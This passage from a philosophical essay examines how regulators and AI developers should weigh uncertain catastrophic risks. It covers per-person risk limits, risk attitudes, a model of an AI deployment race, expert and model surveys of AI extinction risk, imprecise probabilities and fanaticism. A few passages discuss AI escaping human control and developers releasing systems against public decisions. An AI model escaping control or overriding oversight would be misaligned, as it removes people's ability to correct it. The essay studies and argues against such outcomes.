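In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a marksman can prevent it only by shooting the skier. It is permissible to kill a skier who means to cause the avalanche, but absolutely forbidden to kill one who doesn't know about it. If each skier has an independent chance *p* of being innocent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

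$$1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2.$$

At *p* = 6 percent, this is 11.6 percent. The marksman may shoot either skier, since 6 percent is below the limit, but he may not shoot both. If he judges each shot separately, he may kill both with two bullets, but killing both with one bullet would break the rule. The verdict then depends on the number of bullets, which should not matter.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit on risk should apply to each possible victim separately. Neither skier faces more than a 6 percent chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. A limit for each person also suits regulating technology better than a limit on the chance of harming anyone at all, which large projects would nearly always exceed.

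Michael Huemer pointed out that limits on the risk to each person also have problems. Under a 1 percent limit, a company could expose 1,000 people to a 0.9 percent chance of death, killing nine on average, but could not expose one person to a 1.1 percent chance. The bullets problem also recurs when several risks fall on the same person. Twenty technologies that each carry a 0.9 percent risk, which is below the limit, would together give her about a 17 percent chance of dying.

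Another approach returns to the moralist who caps the value of saving lives at 100 units and counts killing an innocent person as a loss of 1,000. On that scale, saving enough people can justify up to a 10 percent risk that the person killed is innocent. This removes the sharp cut-off but doesn't resolve the skier case. If saving ten people is worth 50 units and saving twenty is worth 67, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, shooting one has a net value of 10 and shooting both has a net value of −13. The marksman should then save one group of ten and let the other die, though their situations are identical.

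The most workable version of the rights-based view is probably for a regulator to limit each person's combined exposure from all sources and also count expected deaths. But counting expected deaths means adding up risks across people, so this approach supplements the utilitarian calculation more than it replaces it.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose a government can either cut air pollution, which would give everyone about six more months of life, or prevent fatal road accidents, which would add three months on average by sparing a few people an early death. Cleaner air adds more expected life-years, but a cautious citizen might prefer safer roads.

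Lara Buchak argues that anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk. If it is unknown, the chooser should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is an acquaintance with either a muscle spasm, which heat would cure, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain from a pulled muscle or moderate pain from a spasm. A chooser who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should therefore use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak suggests that giving the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution.

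Applying this to a group is harder. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives an example with two people, whom we can again call Ann and Bob. Both are cautious in Buchak's sense, and square the probability of the better outcome, so they treat a one-in-two chance as one in four.

| Option | If heads | If tails | Total well-being | Sum of their own valuations |
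|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Bob 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss | Ann 11, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 11 | 11 | 5.5 |

Ann and Bob each value the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both prefer the status quo. But the toss is certain to produce the larger total, so a total utilitarian has to choose it against the wishes of everyone affected. Harsanyi avoids this conflict only by assuming that individuals follow expected-utility theory, in which case each would value the toss at 5.5 and accept it.

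Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes to risk belongs with moral theories that require choices to be justifiable to each person, not with theories that judge choices only by how good the outcomes are. This matters for an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who combines people's attitudes to risk into one cautious attitude, applies it to total well-being, and finds that total utilitarians may have to favour human extinction because the future could go terribly wrong. Pettigrew's method would also impose the coin toss on Ann and Bob, and Mogensen argues that respect for their attitudes cannot be what supports the method.

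Adding up people's own valuations also fails when a choice affects who will exist, because someone who may never be born has no well-being in some of the outcomes. One repair is to value each possible population by its members' own attitudes and then apply the cautious weighting again across populations. In a case that Mogensen credits to Timothy L. Williamson, adding one person with a life worth living to one of three possible futures lowers the score from about 6.7 to 4.6, although nobody else is affected. The extra person gives two of the futures the same population, so the method counts the uncertainty between them twice. Buchak's principle may therefore help a regulator decide about drugs or road safety, but it gives little guidance on technologies that mainly affect later generations.

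### How a race produces a risk that nobody would choose

In these examples, one official chooses for everybody. With advanced AI, several developers can each calculate their own expected gain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both developers suffer if it is not.

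Suppose, using invented figures, that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each developer would lose 500 in a catastrophe. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. A developer that lets its rival deploy gets no prize and still bears the risk, so its expected value is −0.2 × 500 = −100.

| | Catastrophe costs each 500 | Catastrophe costs each 1,000 |
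|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −130 |
| Let the rival deploy | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 70 | 70 |
| Total for both if one deploys | −130 | −330 |
| Total if neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the cost of a catastrophe leaves the advantage of going first at 70, because the developer bears the extra loss whether it deploys or waits. Tan's "suicide region" covers cases in which a developer races although it expects to lose by deploying. With a catastrophe cost of 500, this happens when the prize is worth between 12.5 and 137.5. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait unless the prize was worth at least 262.5. Even this planner leaves out everyone outside the race, whose gains and losses a utilitarian would also count.

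The result depends on each developer being sure that the other will deploy. Suppose instead that if one developer waits, its rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys. Waiting is then worth −100*q*, which is better than −30 as long as *q* is below 30 percent. If a catastrophe would cost each developer 1,000, waiting is better up to a *q* of 65 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore does discourage racing when the rival might hold back. Using an earlier model, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which each side can take the other's acceleration for granted. Whether that is true of AI depends on what the developers expect of each other, which agreements and inspections might change.

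A developer's confidence in its own safety work makes the race worse. If a developer thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, deploying first also avoids an additional 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 500, this "saviour premium" raises the advantage of deploying first from 70 to 120, and if it counts as a loss of 1,000, to 170. The developers who fear a catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Fortune (2026) describes this reasoning in its report on a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The company believes that no rival will act as responsibly, and so that it has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Tan finds versions of the argument in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though at most one of them can be right that their company is the safest.

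Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could require developers to post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification. For developers to choose as the planner would, the penalty has to be twice one developer's loss from the catastrophe, or 1,000 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral equal to the losses from global ruin, though a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe launches. The developers could also agree to share the prize, and in the example the loser would need about 48 percent of it. That is more feasible in principle, but the winner would have to honour the agreement after gaining what Tan assumes is decisive power over the loser.

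### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, argues that the moral views of the people building AI are a source of danger. A forum post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. According to the essay, total utilitarianism gives no special weight to human beings. If AIs could feel more pleasure than people from the same resources, giving everything to AIs might produce the most total pleasure. Utilitarians at AI companies might then accept a risk of human extinction in order to fill the universe with happy machines.

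The essay says that a large fraction of people in AI development hold or lean toward utilitarian views, but it cites no survey. Its only numbers are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He thinks about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses, and someone can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian. The essay also lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect senior staff, mostly at Anthropic, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These ties are poor evidence of what anyone would sacrifice, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

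Other evidence is mixed. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, quotes the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier as saying that the few people who want AI to replace humanity hold very influential positions. Fortune, by contrast, reports a public warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed with a departing colleague that staff earnestly believe AI could kill people on a vast scale.

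Utilitarians can reasonably reply that anyone who wants a universe full of well-being has strong reasons to keep humans alive and in control, at least until they know much more about machine minds. An AI that escaped human control might not be conscious, or it might suffer, and nothing guarantees that its goals would include anyone's happiness, even its own. Utilitarians can also answer the essay's complaint about impartiality by pointing out that counting everyone's well-being equally implied that slavery was wrong at a time when many people found that conclusion unwelcome.

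But this reply depends on facts that could change. The essay cites a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that would give AIs 99.99 percent of resources and leave humans 0.01 percent. If well-being were proportional to resources, human survival would account for one ten-thousandth of the total. A strict total utilitarian would then give up human survival to raise the chance of the AI future by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. The essay is right that most people would find this appalling, and the theory cannot rule it out in principle.

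The practical danger is that someone will act alone on such a calculation. In the essay's example, the public votes to limit AI's power and an employee releases a system anyway. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If any of them can release it, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. A rule utilitarian like Harsanyi therefore has good reason to support a rule that no developer may override a public decision, however favourable its own estimate.

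The essay suggests that the government might eventually block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. It also recommends "Eigenism", which weights each person's well-being by how closely connected they are to the person choosing. This is an odd remedy for risks imposed on the public, since it would let developers count their friends and colleagues for more than the strangers they endanger. Removing utilitarians would not stop a race like the one Tan describes, because the developers in it care only about their own payoffs. At the prices in his example, a utilitarian who added up everyone's losses would refuse to deploy.

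## Where the probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

In Tan's model of the race, each developer knows that its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Nobody has a number like that for real AI systems. For familiar hazards, analysts estimate the probability of harm by counting past cases. For new ones, they use frequencies from similar hazards, model how the harm would happen, or ask experts.

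When analysts estimate a new technology's risk from the record of similar ones, the result depends on what they count as similar. Suppose, using invented figures, that two of the world's 400 reactors have had a serious accident, and that both were among the 100 with the same cooling system as a planned new one. The new reactor's estimated risk is 0.5 percent if analysts compare it with all 400 reactors and 2 percent if they compare it only with those 100. Two accidents are too few to show whether the cooling system mattered.

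A model estimates the chance of a harm from the steps that lead to it. If a chemical can escape only when three valves fail, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of an escape is one in 1,000, provided the failures are independent. If the valves fail for a shared reason, such as a power cut, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

Both methods require some idea of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator worried about a new drug's effect on the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. But many of the harms AI might do have never happened, and no one has thought of them yet. The probabilities people quote for extinction by AI therefore come mostly from surveys and forecasting panels.

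### Estimates of extinction risk from AI

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and asked nearly all of them one of three questions about extinction. They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates from the institute's standing panel of experts.

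Two later studies reused the researchers' first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version. Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the original question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
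| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first question, within 100 years | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
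| The same panel | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Close to the researchers' first question | 40–60% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | The researchers' first question | 10% |

Some of these differences are reasonable, since a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than one that kills everybody, but others are not. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answer to the researchers' second question should never be higher than the answer to the first. But the median answer to the second was twice as high. The researchers got their questions at random, so the wording probably explains much of the difference.

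Researchers who answered the same question also disagreed. The middle 90 percent of answers to the first question ranged from zero to 70 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent, over three times the median. A regulator who trusted all 1,321 people equally should use the mean in an expected-value calculation, because the median stays the same no matter how far above it the high answers are.

Who is asked matters at least as much. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The AI researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may help people see it more clearly, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

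AI models agree much more closely than people do. The middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But Kauk warns that their answers are unlikely to be independent, since the models learned from much the same writing, probably including the surveys. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Averaging the answers of 241 models therefore probably provides much less evidence than averaging 241 independent estimates would.

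Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part in the survey, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This is a fair objection to treating the answers as measurements. Grace and colleagues themselves say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

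Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 38 of them with events up to mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that language models reached on three tests, while superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

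Experts may still be underestimating AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert surveyed in April and May 2026 expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. The report notes that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

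The panel's answers link the speed of AI progress to its danger, so underestimating the speed could also mean underestimating the danger. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 20 percent chance, the panel's medians would imply a risk of about 3.6 percent by 2100. If rapid progress had a 50 percent chance, the risk would be 6 percent.

Discussion does little to bring people's estimates closer. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Their estimates started about 20 percentage points apart, and the gap barely narrowed.

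How much the disagreement matters depends on how large AI's benefits would be. In Jones's model with η = 2, an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year is worth an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. The superforecasters' estimate is far below that limit, the researchers' median is almost equal to it, and their mean is well above it. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 29 percent, and every figure in the table except the Harvard audience's is below it.

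### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes experts do have a detailed argument that a technology is safe, and the probability they calculate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let *s* be the stated risk, *e* the chance that the argument is wrong, and *r* the risk of catastrophe if it is wrong. The full probability is then

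$$p=(1-e)\,s+e\,r.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

$$p\approx 0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-4}\approx 10^{-7},$$

or about one in ten million. This is a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800.

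One in 1,000 is a fairly low estimate of how often people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time.

Correct arithmetic does not protect against a bad model or theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution to the yield. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

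Particle colliders are the standard example. Before the RHIC collider in New York State opened, physicists considered whether it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Their main reassurance was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, often at higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. It needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give the argument a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

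In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone still alive would be on a planet that had been lucky, and would see much the same evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Their result is a good reason to keep *r* low, because it shows that a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion.

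The main worry about the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it might make black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such holes would evaporate. Even if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have done harm. If they did neither, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

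According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure can be the actual risk only if the physics behind it is right. How high the risk could be depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the CERN safety report should not be the final word. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it bold to assume this without further argument. But with the numbers in the example above and their world population figure of 6.5 billion, the collider would cause about 650 expected deaths, which is within the limit. The verdict depends on a probability that, as they admit, nobody really knows how to estimate.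 The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that would be very likely even if the risk were one in ten million.

If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only one in a million. In practice, arguments are rarely so independent. All three arguments about black holes appear in one paper by two authors, who could have made a mistake that affects more than one argument. Having other people repeat the calculations helps, as does paying a red team to look for a way the disaster could happen.

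The same correction barely changes moderate estimates. Suppose an argument gives a 10 percent risk and has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Even if the risk is 50 percent when the argument is wrong, the total rises only to 10.04 percent. But nobody has an argument nearly that reliable for any estimate of the risk of extinction by AI.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Philosophers call a set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out "imprecise probabilities". The engineers' 5 to 30 percent in the first driverless-car example is one such set. Suppose a company has developed a drought-resistant crop that might spread into the wild and become a costly weed. Some ecologists think this is impossible, others put the chance as high as 20 percent, and the regulator cannot tell who is right. The table gives invented net benefits in millions of dollars. An option's regret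 is the amount by which its expected value falls below that of the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Crop harmless | Crop invasive | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 20% | Largest regret, 0–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant everywhere | 100 | −700 | 20 | −60 | 60 |
| Plant in one region | 50 | −300 | 15 | −20 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The option with the highest expected value depends on which probability in the set is used. It is planting everywhere if the chance of an invasion is below about 11 percent, planting in one region if the chance is between 11 and 14 percent, and the ban if the chance is higher.

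A regulator who averages the ends of the range gets 10 percent and allows planting everywhere. One who maximises the worst expected value bans the crop, because at 20 percent both kinds of planting lose money. One who minimises the largest regret allows planting in one region. All three regulators have the same facts and assign the same value to each outcome.

Averaging is simple and takes everyone's opinion into account, but someone has to decide whose opinions to include and how much weight to give each. If the regulator invited a few additional worried ecologists and the average rose to 12 percent, planting in one region would have the highest expected value.

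If the regulator maximises the worst expected value, only the most pessimistic estimate affects the decision. If that estimate were 14 percent instead of 20, the regulator would allow planting in one region, which would still be worth $1 million in the worst case. Adding one ecologist who estimated 15 percent would bring back the ban, no matter how many others estimated zero.

A stranger problem with minimising regret is that removing an option the regulator had already rejected can change its choice. Suppose a court rules that the regulator cannot ban the crop. At 20 percent, the best option is now planting in one region, at −20, instead of a ban, at zero. The largest regret from planting everywhere therefore falls from 60 to 40, while the largest regret from planting in one region is still 50. To minimise regret, the regulator should now switch from planting in one region to planting everywhere.

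With only two options, minimising regret amounts to using the midpoint of the range of probabilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) shows this for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating him aggressively. If watching is worth 1 when he is healthy and 0 when he is ill, and treatment is worth 0.7 either way, treatment is better once illness is more than 30 percent likely. A doctor who knows only that the chance of illness is between 10 and 60 percent should treat him, because the midpoint, 35 percent, is above that threshold.

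### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All three rules assume that the table has a column for everything that might happen. Dominitz and Manski add a catch-all outcome for surprises. They give each outcome, including the catch-all, a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs among the possibilities. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a regulator can give surprises more weight without giving any listed outcome less.

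Nobody knows what an unlisted surprise would cost, but the regulator may be able to set limits. Let *D* be the weighted advantage of planting over a ban in the listed outcomes, and μ the weight on surprises. Suppose that in a surprise, planting would turn out worse than a ban by at least *L* and at most *H*. Then

$$\text{plant if } D\ge \mu H,\qquad \text{ban if } D\le \mu L.$$

In between, the rule gives no answer.

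Suppose the weights are 0.9 for a harmless crop, 0.1 for an invasive one and 0.05 for surprises. Without surprises, planting everywhere has an advantage of $20 million over a ban. If a surprise could cost at most $300 million more than a ban, μ*H* is $15 million and the regulator should plant. If it would cost at least $500 million more, μ*L* is $25 million and the regulator should ban the crop. If the extra cost could be anything from nothing to $1 billion, the method does not rank the two options.

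The regret version does give an answer in that last case. Banning a harmless crop has a weighted regret of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Planting has a weighted regret of 70 if the crop is invasive and 50 if a surprise costs $1 billion. Under this version, the regulator should allow planting unless a surprise could cost $1.8 billion or more.

Dominitz and Manski connect the case where *L* is not negative with precautionary principles, which favour options less open to bad surprises. But some surprises are good, so *L* may well be negative. They also admit that people may find it hard to choose a weight for the catch-all. But under their method, a regulator who fears the unknown must specify how bad it would have to be, and others can then dispute that figure.

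Carpenter and colleagues would rather reduce the number of surprises. They propose that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

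The method would address van Erven's complaint about missing mechanisms. It could also calm exaggerated fears, since some frightening scenarios look much less likely once someone spells out each step. But underwriters have no record of AI disasters either, so their figures would still be opinions, though about something more specific.

### Cluelessness

Some consequences are too remote for any team to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Robert Nozick's example of neolithic people trying to work out how their choices would affect the twenty-first century. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that everyone is in roughly this position. Even small acts can change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so their effects do not fade over time. If the right act is the one with the best consequences over all time, nobody seems able to tell which act that is.

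Lenman's objection depends on the claim that people cannot even estimate the probabilities of distant effects well enough to compare their options. Uncertainty alone does not cause this problem, since Jill knows which drug to prescribe without knowing which one will cure her patient.

Hilary Greaves thinks the claim fails in "simple" cases. Picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right might, through a long chain of accidents, cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, but so might using the right hand. Because the evidence is perfectly balanced, the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil, which is as likely to prevent the end of the world as to cause it. Lenman doubts that a lack of evidence either way justifies treating two possibilities as equally likely, and philosophers have long disputed principles of that kind.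 Still, it is hard to believe that anyone should agonise over which hand to use.

Greaves calls a case "complex" when there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. The driverless taxis are an example. On the earlier figures, licensing them now saves 100 lives in expectation. But it might also bring money into AI research and speed up the development of more dangerous systems, or give regulators practice that later helps them prevent a disaster. If a trillion people could live in the future, a change of one in ten billion in the chance of extinction is worth as much as those 100 lives. Nobody can estimate the taxis' effect on the risk of extinction that precisely, or even say whether they raise or lower it.

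Suppose the long-run effect could range from 10,000 expected lives lost to 10,000 saved, so that licensing now could be anywhere from 9,900 lives worse than waiting to 10,100 better. Greaves tentatively holds that when the probabilities are this indeterminate, so is what one ought to do. On a more permissive view, an option is acceptable if it has the higher expected value on at least one probability in the set. Andreas Mogensen worries that this view would permit nearly everything. The city could either license the taxis or refuse them, and the 100 expected deaths would not count against either choice.

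Other rules do give an answer, but not always a good one. Maximising the worst expected value favours waiting if the city treats waiting as zero and applies its uncertainty to licensing, but favours licensing if the city treats licensing as the baseline. Minimising the maximum regret avoids this problem and favours licensing, since the city could regret at most 9,900 lives if it licenses and 10,100 if it waits. It favours licensing only because the long-run range is the same size in both directions, and the city has no better evidence for that than for anything else about the distant future.

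David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen have explored using rules of thumb to make decisions when probabilities are unreliable. But we can learn from experience only whether a rule for testing vehicles reduces deaths over ten years, not what effects it will have over a thousand.

Rule utilitarians like Harsanyi may be a little better off. Joanna Burch-Brown suggests that the long-run effects of everyone following a rule can be easier to predict than those of a single act. A general practice of testing dangerous products before selling them probably has better effects over the centuries than not testing them, even if nobody can trace the effects of one test. How much this helps is unclear, particularly for a decision that will only come up once.

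Cluelessness also matters less when an option's intended long-run effect is large. Shulman and Thornley's package of safety measures is supposed to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An unknown side effect that raised the chance by one in ten billion could not cancel that, but one as large as the intended benefit could, for example if some of the safety research also helped developers build more capable systems sooner.

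## Fanaticism and small probabilities of extreme outcomes

In the driverless-taxi example, a change of one in ten billion in the chance of extinction was worth as much as 100 lives, because a trillion people might live in the future. If the future could hold a thousand times as many people, a change a thousand times smaller would be worth the same 100 lives. The expected-value formula puts no limit on how far this can go, so a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any benefit that a technology is certain to bring.

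Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the thesis that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it precisely as the claim that, for any value *v* and any probability ε above zero, there is a finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a matching claim for harms, that any sure harm is better than a chance ε of some large enough harm.

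The derivation from expected value takes one line. The gamble is worth ε*V*, so it is better than the sure good whenever

$$V>\frac{v}{\varepsilon}.$$

Someone who maximises expected value will prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of more than a trillion lives to a sure good of 1,000 lives, unless no outcome could be that good. Total utilitarianism sets no upper limit on value, because one more good life always makes the world better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that maximising expected value leads to fanaticism (which they call "recklessness") exactly when value has no upper limit.

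Buchak's kind of caution does not avoid fanaticism. Someone who squares the probability of the better outcome treats one chance in a billion as one in a billion billion. She needs a prize a billion times larger than an expected-value maximizer would before she gives up the 1,000 lives, but she will still give them up if the prize is large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named the best-known example "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man will keep his word, and he values the money at one happy day. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. In expectation, Pascal gains 100 happy days and loses one, so he hands over the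 wallet.

If Pascal had been a thousand times more doubtful, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as many days. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. For that reply to work, his confidence would have to fall at least as fast as the promises grew, and a mugger can name a vastly larger number in a few words.

In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith points out that Pascal's mugging involves an adversary and a more or less made-up probability, unlike a bet on drawing one particular ball from an enormous urn. These are good reasons for Pascal to keep his wallet, especially since paying one mugger would attract others. But a fanatic would still give up any sure benefit for a draw from the urn if the prize were large enough.

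### Astronomical numbers of future lives

Bostrom applied the same arithmetic to technology in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10²³ human beings at a time. Using the stars' energy to run computer simulations of human minds could support about 10³⁸ lives a century. In later work he used a much lower figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth but survives for another billion years.

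The table shows how small a reduction in extinction risk would match two present benefits in expected value, assuming humanity is certain to reach the given population if it avoids extinction. The supercluster figures include only the lives lived in one century.

| Possible future | Lives | Cut worth as much as 100 lives | Cut worth as much as 8 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁴ | about 1 in a million |
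| Biological humans in the supercluster | 10²³ | 1 in 10²¹ | about 1 in 12 trillion |
| Simulated humans in the supercluster | 10³⁸ | 1 in 10³⁶ | about 1 in 10²⁸ |

On the supercluster figures, reducing existential risk by one in ten trillion is worth more than the lives of everybody now alive. Doubts about space travel make little difference to this conclusion. If humanity has only a one-in-a-million chance of ever settling the supercluster, the reduction has to be a million times larger to be worth as much, but that is still only one in ten million.

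Bostrom's paper began by estimating that about 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second that space settlement is delayed. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Counting only the people now alive leads to nearly the opposite advice.

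Expected-value arithmetic is of no practical use for most decisions about technology. If a change of one in 10²¹ in the risk of extinction is worth 100 lives, then a city deciding whether to license driverless taxis should ignore the deaths on its roads and ask whether the licence changes the risk of extinction by that much, which nobody could know.

### Large risks and small contributions

People often describe concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging, but Yudkowsky has firmly rejected the description. He says he does not argue for working on extinction risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge impact, and he thinks the probability of disaster is not tiny. He also argues that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance of an equally large effect, and people should work on that one.

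He is right about the overall risk. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is far larger than the probability in Pascal's mugging. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, without counting future people. Someone can reject fanaticism entirely and still want governments to prevent that risk. Carlsmith likewise thinks a career spent preventing a 1 percent risk to humanity's existence can be worthwhile.

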